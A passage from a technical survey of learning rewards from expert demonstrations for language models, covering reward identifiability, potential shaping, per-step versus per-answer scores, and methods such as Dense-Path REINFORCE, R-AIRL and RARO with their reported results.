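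Demonstrations from an optimal expert don't determine everything about the reward that matters for training with a KL penalty. If the expert is instead noisily rational and the developer knows the noise level, whatever the demonstrations leave undetermined is harmless for training in the same environment. If the developer doesn't know the noise level, the scale of the reward is a guess, because doubling both the rewards and the noise level leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The scale matters because doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$.

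### Scores away from the data

These results assume that the data cover everything the expert might do. A noisily rational expert would eventually write every possible text, but a real dataset may contain only one answer per prompt. According to Skalse and colleagues, when a developer uses a reward in states very different from those reachable in training, the reward's values depend mostly on the learning method's *inductive bias*, meaning the preferences built into the method. The same applies to text unlike any of the demonstrations or the policy's samples. A reward network still scores such text, but its architecture, starting weights and regularisation determine the score.

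A reward with two features is enough to show this. Let

$$r=w_1d+w_2u,$$

where $d$ is 1 if a solution shows a division and $u$ is 1 if it states a unit, and both are 0 otherwise. Suppose every demonstration has both features, every sample from the policy has neither, and fitting continues until demonstrations score 2 and samples score 0. The data then require that $w_1+w_2=2$ and nothing more. Because the features always occur together, both weights receive the same updates, so any difference between them at the start persists.

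| How the developer fits the reward | Both features | Neither | Unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The weights start at $w_1=1.5$ and $w_2=-0.5$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regularisation picks the smallest $w_1^2+4w_2^2$ | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The architecture detects only whether at least one feature is present | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All four rewards fit the data perfectly, and no number of additional demonstrations of the same kind would distinguish between them. An answer of only "3 hours" could score anything from 0 to 2, depending on the reward. An answer of "2 hours" would get the same score as "3 hours", because neither feature depends on the arithmetic.

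Updating the reward during policy training partly fixes this. Once the policy starts to write bare answers, they enter the reward's training data. But the update lowers their score whether or not they are correct, because the expert doesn't write such answers. A verifier with an answer key would pass a correct bare answer, such as "3 hours", the first time the policy wrote it.

A reward model initialized from a capable language model may give sensible scores on unfamiliar questions, but its fit to the demonstrations is not evidence that it does.

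### When the environment changes

Potential shaping is harmless only while its terms cancel. Fu and colleagues point out that if the reward takes only the state and the action as input, the terms can stop cancelling when actions start to lead to different next states. This is because the reward still has the old next state built into it.

For example, suppose an agent can open a database, find a record and report it, and these three steps earn shaped rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It can also answer from memory, for a true reward of 0.4. Then an update breaks the database, so opening it ends the task with a true reward of 0. The fitted reward for opening it is still 0.5, so a policy trained on the fitted reward would open the broken database instead of answering from memory. If the reward took the actual next state as input, the potential there would be 0 because the task has ended. Opening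 the database would then earn 0, and the policy would answer from memory.

AIRL's split into $g$ and $h$ is meant to separate the reward from this kind of shaping. To test it, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, changed the environment, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. In the small random environments, they replaced the transition probabilities. A policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that also depended on actions was only marginally better than random. In a maze, they moved a wall so that the route to the goal ran along the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

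The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs, so it needed a new gait. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What they carried over to the damaged robot | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL's reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
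| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, while with the alternatives it didn't move forwards at all. AIRL's reward had therefore captured something about the goal, but the robot scored only 41% of what was possible with the true reward. Making the reward depend only on the state was not enough by itself. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that scores whole paths, did equally badly with and without this restriction, and it had already performed poorly on the original tasks.

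Even when a reward takes the next state as input, different rewards can have the same average over outcomes and so explain the same demonstrations. For example, a lawyer can settle a claim, which is worth 0.4 to her, or go to court, where she wins half the time. Going to court is worth 0.5 on average whether winning is worth 1 and losing 0 or the reverse, so she would go to court under either reward. If the law changes and such claims succeed 80% of the time, going to court is worth 0.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so a policy should go to court under the first and settle under the second.

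Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: wherever an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any average value, some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly gives the action that value. This result requires that the reward can vary with the outcome. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that after even a tiny change in these probabilities, rewards that fit the demonstrations can differ in the new environment as much as the distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount changes.

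These are worst cases. Anyone would reject a reward under which the lawyer wants to lose, and a method that favours plausible rewards might reject it too. But the developer is then relying on the method's preference, which the demonstrations don't support. The problem mainly concerns agents that use tools or deal with people, because for a model that only writes text, adding a given token to a given text always has the same result.

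### What several experts can settle

Demonstrations from before and after the change in the law would show what the lawyer wants. Suppose she is noisily rational with $\lambda=0.1$, and let $w$ and $l$ be the values of winning and losing. When she wins half her cases, going to court is worth 0.1 more than settling, so she goes to court with odds of $e^{0.1/0.1}$ to 1, or 73% of the time. This frequency gives $0.5w+0.5l=0.5$. After the change, she goes to court 98% of the time if she wants to win and 12% of the time if she wants to lose. A frequency of 98% gives $0.8w+0.2l=0.8$, and the only solution of the two equations is $w=1$ and $l=0$.

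Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of noisily rational experts who share a reward determines that reward up to a constant if they act in two sufficiently different environments, or have two different discount factors in a suitable environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition on the environments in terms of shaping. The reward remains undetermined if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

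In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) check this condition using a matrix that combines the transition probabilities and discounts of both environments. With $n$ states, the experts' behavior determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2n-1$. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features makes identification easier.

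Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, develops independently of everything else. A bonus for rainy days would raise every policy's total reward equally, so no behaviour could reveal it. A prompt is also such a part of the state, because it stays the same while the model writes. A bonus that depends only on the prompt is the per-prompt shift that rules out a fixed pass mark.

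A single expert can be enough under extra assumptions. Cao and colleagues give conditions for two such cases, generalising results by Fu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues (2021). In one case, the reward doesn't depend on the action. In the other, the task has a fixed end and the reward function is the same at every step. The expert's last action there can't affect later rewards, so it gives direct evidence about the immediate reward, which helps to interpret the earlier actions.

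A unique solution can still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy task with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. Every pair of guessed discount factors led to exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

These results are of limited use for plain text, because the environment is the same for every expert and nobody knows how an expert writer discounts later tokens.

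### Wrong models of the expert

The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. In the pump example, the expert writes "2 hours" 10% of the time, and under a noisily rational model, this is a slip. A teacher who deliberately gives a wrong answer one time in ten, to keep students alert, would produce the same data. So would an expert who wants the opposite of $r$ but always chooses badly, because minimising $-r$ is the same as maximising $r$.

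According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Armstrong and Mindermann found in 2018 that a method can't learn both an expert's goals and the expert's irrationality from the same behaviour. If the method favours the simplest combination of goal and decision-making, there are always degenerate solutions it can't exclude. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, for example a reviewer who marks which demonstrations contain mistakes.

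Skalse and Abate then asked how wrong the model of the expert can be before the inferred reward goes wrong:

- **The noise level.** An error here does no harm if the developer only needs to know which policies are better than which. Under the noisily rational models they studied, it is the only error that always preserves this order.
- **The exact pattern of mistakes.** If the developer needs only the best policy, a standard noisily rational model works for any expert who chooses the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error.
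- **The discount or the environment.** Any error, however small, can lead to a reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one.
- **The observed behaviour.** A small error in the expert's estimated probabilities can reverse the inferred preference.

The last result is easy to reproduce with two answers and a noise level of 1. The expert chooses the first answer 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the second, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. To distinguish 50.25% from an even split with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 154,000 answers to the same question. But an expert with such a weak preference loses little from a wrong choice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which may be rare in practice. They also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of the expert caused large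 errors in the reward, but better models reduced them.

People also depart from the standard models in systematic ways. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better and gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight such as $1/(1+t)$. In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefit afterwards is 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth

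$$-1-\tfrac{16}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=1,$$

so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+\tfrac{30}{2}=-1$, and going home is now better.

Someone who doesn't foresee this buys the membership and never uses it. A method that assumes an optimal expert with exponential discounting can explain the purchase only if the membership itself, or going home with one, has some appeal. In fact the person paid for it in order to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that when experts discount non-exponentially, their behaviour alone is generally not enough to identify the optimal policy, even if the method uses the right kind of discounting. Expert writing could have similar faults, for instance if a lawyer plans to check every citation in an opinion but then doesn't.

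### When the ambiguity is harmless

A developer who only wants a good policy may not need to identify the expert's true reward. The 2024 analysis by Skalse and Abate supports this for noisily rational experts. All the rewards that fit such an expert's behaviour rank policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which of them a method finds. This holds only if the expert behaves as the model assumes and the developer uses the reward in the expert's environment and with the expert's discount. With limited data, the policy must also stay close to the demonstrations and samples used for fitting.

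The second condition is not always necessary. Rolland and colleagues describe cases in which two experts don't determine the reward, yet every reward that fits both experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching requires even less, since its guarantee holds whatever weights the expert gives the features.

The reply is strongest when the goal is to match the expert, but SFT can also be used for that. To surpass the expert by removing mistakes, a developer has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and in the model of the expert this is an assumption. To score unfamiliar answers as a verifier would, the reward has to be correct where the demonstrations barely constrain it. In the pump example, the ambiguity does no harm if the policy only chooses among the three answers that the expert and the reference already produce. The answer "0.125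 days" is also correct, but neither has ever produced it, so its score depends on how the network happens to generalise.

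## Choosing between one score per answer and one per step

A learned reward can score a whole answer once (an *outcome* or *sparse* reward) or score each token or reasoning step (a *per-step* or *dense* reward). Potential shaping can move reward from one step to another without contradicting any demonstration, so per-step scores need justification beyond the demonstrations.

### Credit assignment

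*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of an output caused its success or failure. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a solver correctly divides 900 by 5 but then converts 180 minutes to 2 hours, training makes the correct division less probable along with the wrong conversion.

Comparing several answers partly solves this problem. If all eight answers to the pump question open with the same division, those tokens get two pushes of $+1.73$ and six of $-0.58$, which cancel apart from rounding. Only tokens after the point where the answers diverge get a net push. But answers that make the same calculation in different words diverge early, and then the unwanted pushes cancel only on average over many samples.

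*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, calls uniform credit crude but workable for shorter outputs. A school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a run that long fails because of a wrong command in the third turn, uniform credit penalizes the dozens of correct actions after it as much as the mistake.

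### What a step score can mean

People can label steps directly. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies each label to all the text up to a step, because steps after an error inherit it, which makes it unclear whether they are correct in themselves. Labelling a solution therefore means finding its first error. A model trained on such labels is called a *process reward model*. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a version that estimates the probability that each step is correct and is trained to maximise the probability of the labelled error position.

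If there is an answer key, a program can also produce the labels. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, has a model continue the solution several times from a given step and labels the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. Suppose the policy solves the pump question 25% of the time from the start, 60% after the division and 95% after a correct conversion. Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of solving the question gives 0.35 for the division, 0.35 for the conversion and 0.05 for a correct final line. A conversion to 2 hours might lower the chance from 60% to 5%, which gives a score of $-0.55$.

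These numbers depend on the policy as well as the step. If the policy often rechecked its conversions, the same mistake would lower the numbers less. Computing them also requires a verifier to check every continuation, and a developer with only demonstrations doesn't have one.

A step score learned from demonstrations usually measures how much more typical a token is of expert text than of some other text. Its construction does not guarantee that it estimates correctness or the chance of success. Zhang treats such scores as proxies unless someone calibrates them, for example against the results of continuing from that step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model scores plausible-looking steps above valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

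Results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, give an idea of how much step labels matter. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on fully correct ones, so a model that never reports an error gets 0. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with additional large-scale step supervision did best overall, while one trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

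### Dividing a total among tokens

Outcome data cannot replace step labels, because every division of an answer's total among its tokens fits such data equally well. Let $R(y)$ be the total for a complete answer, and let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be any token scores that add up to $R(y)$ for every answer. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix $s_t$, so the sum of the scores so far depends only on the prefix. Call this sum $\Phi(s_t)$, and set $\Phi$ to 0 for complete answers. Then

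$$r(s_t,a_t)=R_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is $R(y)$ at the last token and 0 before it. This is potential shaping with $\gamma=1$, so every such division has the same best policy. In a maze, by contrast, several routes can lead to the same square, and the running total could depend on the route.

*RED* (2024) likewise treats all redistributions with the same cumulative sum as equivalent. They also give the demonstrations the same likelihood, because the policy that a reward implies depends only on the total. Pass-or-fail results and preferences between complete answers can't distinguish between them either.

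A dense reward can still make training easier. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide a reward model's score among tokens according to its attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each token. They prove that this is a form of potential-based shaping, and training was faster and more stable in their experiments. The proof assumes that an answer's prefix determines its ending, which is exactly true only if the model always writes its most probable token. The method may help a policy reach the optimum for a given total score, but it does not make that score more accurate.

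### The reward inside an SFT model

SFT already provides a log-probability for every token. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT is a form of IRL and that these log-probabilities contain a dense reward.

Their argument uses IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning), an IRL method that learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the value of writing token $a$ after text $s$, including everything that follows. The value of the text is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and a noisily rational expert with a noise level of 1 writes token $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. The reward for one token is $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$. Without a discount or a penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises

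$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ in each term turns the sum into

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_0)-V(s_T).$$

The two $V(s_0)$ terms cancel, and a complete answer has value $V(s_T)=0$, so $J$ is exactly the SFT objective. The language model's *logits*, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, serve as $Q$.

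The assumptions about the environment, predictable transitions and no discount, suit text. The lack of a penalty on the reward is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy, where $\mu$ measures how strongly convex the penalty is. Without a penalty, $\mu$ is 0, so this guarantee doesn't cover the reward in the SFT equivalence.

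Rearranging the definitions gives

$$\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

so the log-probability is a shaped version of $r$. SFT doesn't determine $r$ itself, because it leaves open the free number per state that Cao and colleagues counted. For example, adding 5 to every logit at one position doesn't change the SFT loss. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, accordingly equate logits with $Q$ only up to a constant for each state. They also derive a different reward from SFT, based on $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{base}})$, because they assume a KL penalty towards the base model instead of an entropy bonus.

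### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total and a policy trained on them learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, then works as follows:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations, saving the halfway checkpoint and the final model.
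2. Start the policy from the final model and have it write answers to the same prompts.
3. Give every token the score $\hat r$.
4. For each token, add up the scores from that token to the end of the answer. Raise or lower the token's log-probability in proportion to this sum, with a very weak KL penalty.

Li and colleagues tested this on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations written by other language models. GPT-4o compared the new policies' answers with those of the SFT model on three sets of instructions, and the new policies won 55.2% to 66.8% of the comparisons. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, they gained 0.2 to 0.5 points over SFT.

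Li and colleagues also tried giving the same total score once, at the end of the answer. Giving each token the sum of the scores from that point onward did better in every comparison, by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points for three of the models and by 11 to 14 for Mistral. This is evidence that dense scores make training less noisy, but not that they identify the important tokens, because both methods have the same expected update in basic REINFORCE. The per-token sums leave out only the scores before a given token, which are fixed by its prefix, and multiplying a fixed number by $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ gives zero on average. In the practical version, clipping and normalisation mean this holds only approximately.

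### What the log-ratio measures

Over a whole answer, the scores add up to

$$\sum_t\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is how much more probable the second half of SFT made the answer. Subtracting the checkpoint is not a potential shaping, because the subtracted total differs between answers. The equivalence theorem therefore supports $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as a reward, while the successful experiments optimise something else. When Li and colleagues used $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone, the policies won only 40.3% to 50.6% of comparisons with the SFT model. Even in theory it offers no improvement when combined with the entropy bonus that the derivation assumes, since the best policy is then the SFT model itself.

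In the pump example, suppose SFT ends at the expert's frequencies and the checkpoint is halfway between them and the starting model.

| Answer | Halfway | After SFT | Log-ratio | Best policy at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "180 minutes" | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.56 | 0.10 |
| "3 hours" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| "2 hours" | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.06 |

The last column uses a KL penalty towards the SFT model. Training continues in the direction SFT was already moving. In this example, this reduces wrong answers from 10% to 6%, but it also halves the frequency of the correct "180 minutes", which scores below the wrong answer.

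Such extrapolation could explain the higher win rates even if the score doesn't measure correctness. Li and colleagues found that a baseline near the middle of SFT worked best, which is at least as consistent with the score measuring recent change as with it recovering a preference. It would have been useful to compare against a control that samples each token from probabilities adjusted by the same ratio, without any reinforcement learning.

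Li and colleagues' evidence for credit assignment is one edited solution. When they changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low score and most other scores barely changed. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger test of a process reward model that also uses the log-ratio of two language models. The model's average F1 on ProcessBench was 23.8 when the score covered the whole prefix and 25.4 when it covered only the current step. That test didn't use Li and colleagues' models, but it shows that a log-ratio does not always detect errors well.

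### How R-AIRL trains a token classifier

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network to score reasoning and compare different densities directly. Their method is Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL). A token classifier estimates the probability that the text up to each token belongs to a set of good solutions, and the reward is the log-odds of that probability. Fanconi and colleagues use three versions:

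- **Sparse:** only the last token gets a score.
- **Interval:** every 15th token gets a score, which also applies to the tokens just before it.
- **Dense:** every token gets its own score.

The good solutions are the expert's and any from the policy that reach the same final answer. The bad ones are policy solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with deliberate errors added. For GSM8K, a program adds these errors by changing an operator or a number, or by swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the other two datasets, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to wrong answers.

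Sorting by answer puts policy text in both sets, so style alone no longer separates them. It also amounts to checking against a reference answer, since on GSM8K matching a correct expert's answer means matching the answer key. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 31% when all expert solutions counted as good and all policy solutions as bad, and 56% with sorting by answer. Adding the deliberate errors improved the classifier's ranking of solutions but raised accuracy to 58% at most.

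Despite its name, this classifier leaves out the policy's own probability, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes in AIRL's discriminator. Its output could therefore become flat as the policy approached the expert, as GAIL's does, if the data weren't sorted by answer. Sorting gives it something to learn as long as some answers disagree.

### Training results

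Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on three datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), university-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). Each figure is the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly in one attempt. The last column shows results from training on a true outcome reward, which uses the answer key.

| Dataset and model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | True outcome reward |
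|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
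| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

The sparse reward was the best of the three in seven of nine settings, or six using the slightly different dense figures for MedReason elsewhere in the paper. It beat SFT by about 14 to 16 percentage points on GSM8K. On the other datasets the difference ranged from $-3.9$ to $+1.7$ points, mostly within the margins of error. Part of the gap on GSM8K may come from SFT making the models worse, since they had already learned to follow instructions. Fanconi and colleagues give no scores for the models before this training, so we can't check. They also picked each method's checkpoint by its accuracy on validation questions, which requires an answer key.

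The true outcome reward did better than every version of R-AIRL in all nine settings. So when a program can compare final answers, using that comparison directly as the reward is simpler and probably more accurate. R-AIRL would be more valuable for tasks such as writing legal opinions, but those have no final answer for sorting the policy's outputs. Fanconi and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks.

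The dense results provide little evidence about per-token credit. Before each policy update, R-AIRL averages the token scores of an answer, compares the averages within the group as in GRPO, and gives every token in the answer the same advantage, whatever its own score. The experiment therefore compares three ways of scoring a whole answer.

The average step score can rank answers differently from the last score, so the dense reward isn't a redistribution of the sparse one. Suppose one solution looks good until its wrong final answer, with step scores of 2, 2 and $-2$, and another begins badly but ends correctly, with scores of $-1$, 0 and 2. The averages are 0.67 and 0.33, so the dense reward ranks the wrong solution higher. The sparse reward uses only the last scores and ranks the right solution higher. PURE, a method that Zhang describes, scores a solution by its worst step, which also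 ranks the right solution higher here.

Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense version's instability to classification errors on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. The dense version still came within a point of the sparse one for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

### Locating errors and choosing among answers

The token scores are more useful for locating errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one operator or number in the reasoning of correct GSM8K solutions but kept the final answer, so checking only the answer would miss the error. They then guessed that the error was where the reward dropped most sharply. The table gives the percentage of guesses within 1 or 7 tokens of the change, with the chance level in brackets.

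| Reward model | Dense, within 1 token | Dense, within 7 tokens | Interval, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The highest score, 86.1%, looks less impressive given that chance is 56.0%. The dense scores within 1 token are stronger evidence because they are four to five times chance. But the classifier had trained on the same kinds of artificial error, and the paper gives only individual examples for naturally occurring errors.

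The learned reward can also choose among several answers without further training. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the policy trained on it, it was more accurate than a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the dense Qwen2.5-7B policy on GSM8K, but that policy still reached only 55.7%, compared with 85.8% for the sparse policy with one attempt. Reward models trained on other datasets or with other base models also raised accuracy when choosing among answers from Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

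Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, needs no reward model. With 16 answers from the SFT models on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, it beat the learned reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. Weighting the votes by the reward usually improved on plain voting, but by at most 2.2 points. The reward is more useful when there are few answers to vote on, or when answers are too varied for voting to work. R-AIRL's experiments cover only the first case.

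### What speaks for each choice

One score per answer is the safer choice for short answers and for a first attempt at any task. It is what demonstrations constrain, and it gave the best results in most R-AIRL settings. Comparing several answers to the same prompt already provides some credit assignment.

The case for per-step scores is stronger for longer outputs, and strongest for agents that take dozens of actions. It also depends on having information about individual steps. If experts can mark the first error in a sample of outputs, the developer can train a process reward model on those labels, or at least test whether a reward fitted to demonstrations finds the same errors. Scores that fail this test may still speed up training, but the developer shouldn't treat them as evidence that a step is valid.

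A developer can get some of the benefit of both by keeping the answer's score as the total and using step scores only to redistribute it. If $\Phi$ is any running estimate of how well an answer is going, each token gets $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, and the last token also gets the answer's score. Errors in $\Phi$ can slow training or make it noisier, but they don't change which policy is best. The algorithm has to credit each token with the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, as Dense-Path REINFORCE does, because averaging the rewards over the answer would discard the credit assignment.

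## Training a policy against the learned reward

A policy changes as it trains, so it soon writes answers unlike any in the data used to fit the reward. A developer can limit how far the policy moves, or refit the reward to the new answers as they appear. *Escaping the Verifier* (Locke Cai, Max Ryabinin and Ivan Provilkov, ICML 2026) presents RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which mainly relies on refitting the reward. Two of the paper's three tasks also have a verifier, so the results show how much of a verifier's benefit a reward learned from demonstrations can provide.

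### How RARO works

The reward comes from a *critic*, a language model that reads a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, without labels that show which is which. It reasons in writing, then names the better answer or declares a tie. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of questions with their expert answers, and have the policy write 16 answers to each question, reasoning before each one.
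2. Remove the policy's reasoning, pair each of its answers with the expert's answer, and have the critic judge the pair.
3. Give the policy a reward of 1 if the critic prefers its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the critic prefers the expert's answer.
4. Have the critic judge a second set of pairs, half from the current batch and half from a *replay buffer* that stores all earlier pairs. Give the critic a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie (0.5 for poetry) and 0 for picking the policy's answer.
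5. Update the policy and the critic together with GRPO, using a weak KL penalty of $\beta=0.001$.

The policy and the critic are the same network with different prompts, so the last step is a single update to their shared weights. The likelihood gradient justifies a critic that evaluates one answer at a time. The comparison and the tie were added for practical reasons.

The critic's prompt also gives it a starting standard that doesn't come from the demonstrations. For mathematics, the prompt instructs the model to determine which answer is correct, and for poetry, to judge as an expert poetry critic. Training then rewards the critic for recognising the expert's answer.

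The tie reward determines the range of probabilities over which the critic should answer "tie". If the critic assigns probability $p$ to the first answer being the expert's, picking the likelier answer earns $\max(p,1-p)$ on average. A tie earns 0.55, so it is the better choice only when $p$ is between 0.45 and 0.55.

Suppose the expert's answer to the pump question is "3 hours". If the policy also writes "3 hours", the critic can't tell the answers apart, so it should output a tie, and the policy gets a reward of 0.6. If the policy writes "2 hours", a critic that can do the arithmetic picks the expert's answer, and the policy gets a reward of 0.

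The answer "180 minutes" is a harder case. It and the expert's "3 hours" are both correct, so the prompt favours a tie. But if the expert nearly always writes hours, the critic gets more reward for picking "3 hours", and the policy then gets none for a correct answer. Comparing answers doesn't by itself stop the reward from favouring the expert's habits.

Without the tie option, the critic would have to choose arbitrarily between identical answers. The policy would get a reward of 1 for some copies of "3 hours" and 0 for others, and GRPO would treat that noise as a difference in quality.

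### Results on tasks with a verifier

In RARO's version of Countdown, a model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the expert answers. For 19, 11, 48 and 6, one trained policy found $48/(19-(11+6))$ on its twentieth attempt within a single chain of reasoning. The second task, DeepMath, has about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on each task with RARO, and trained the same models with a verifier (RLVR) for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

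| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | RLVR | Share of RLVR's gain that RARO recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 60% |

The last column divides RARO's gain over the untrained model by RLVR's gain. The 94% on Countdown partly reflects the untrained model's very low score there, since SFT alone recovers 69%. Relative to SFT, RARO closes 81% of the gap to RLVR on Countdown and 64% on DeepMath at 7B.

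The lay summary of *Escaping the Verifier* describes RARO as coming close to training with automatic checkers. This description fits the results on Countdown, where the gap is 3.3 points and each result has a standard deviation of about 1.5. It fits less well on DeepMath, where the gap at 7B is 8.7 points and each result has a standard deviation of about 2.

A likely reason for the difference is how hard the answers are to check. To check a Countdown answer, the critic only has to evaluate an expression, such as $(45-23)+(20/10)$. When two DeepMath answers disagree, the critic often has to solve the problem itself. In one published example, it evaluates a double integral from scratch before choosing between two answers.

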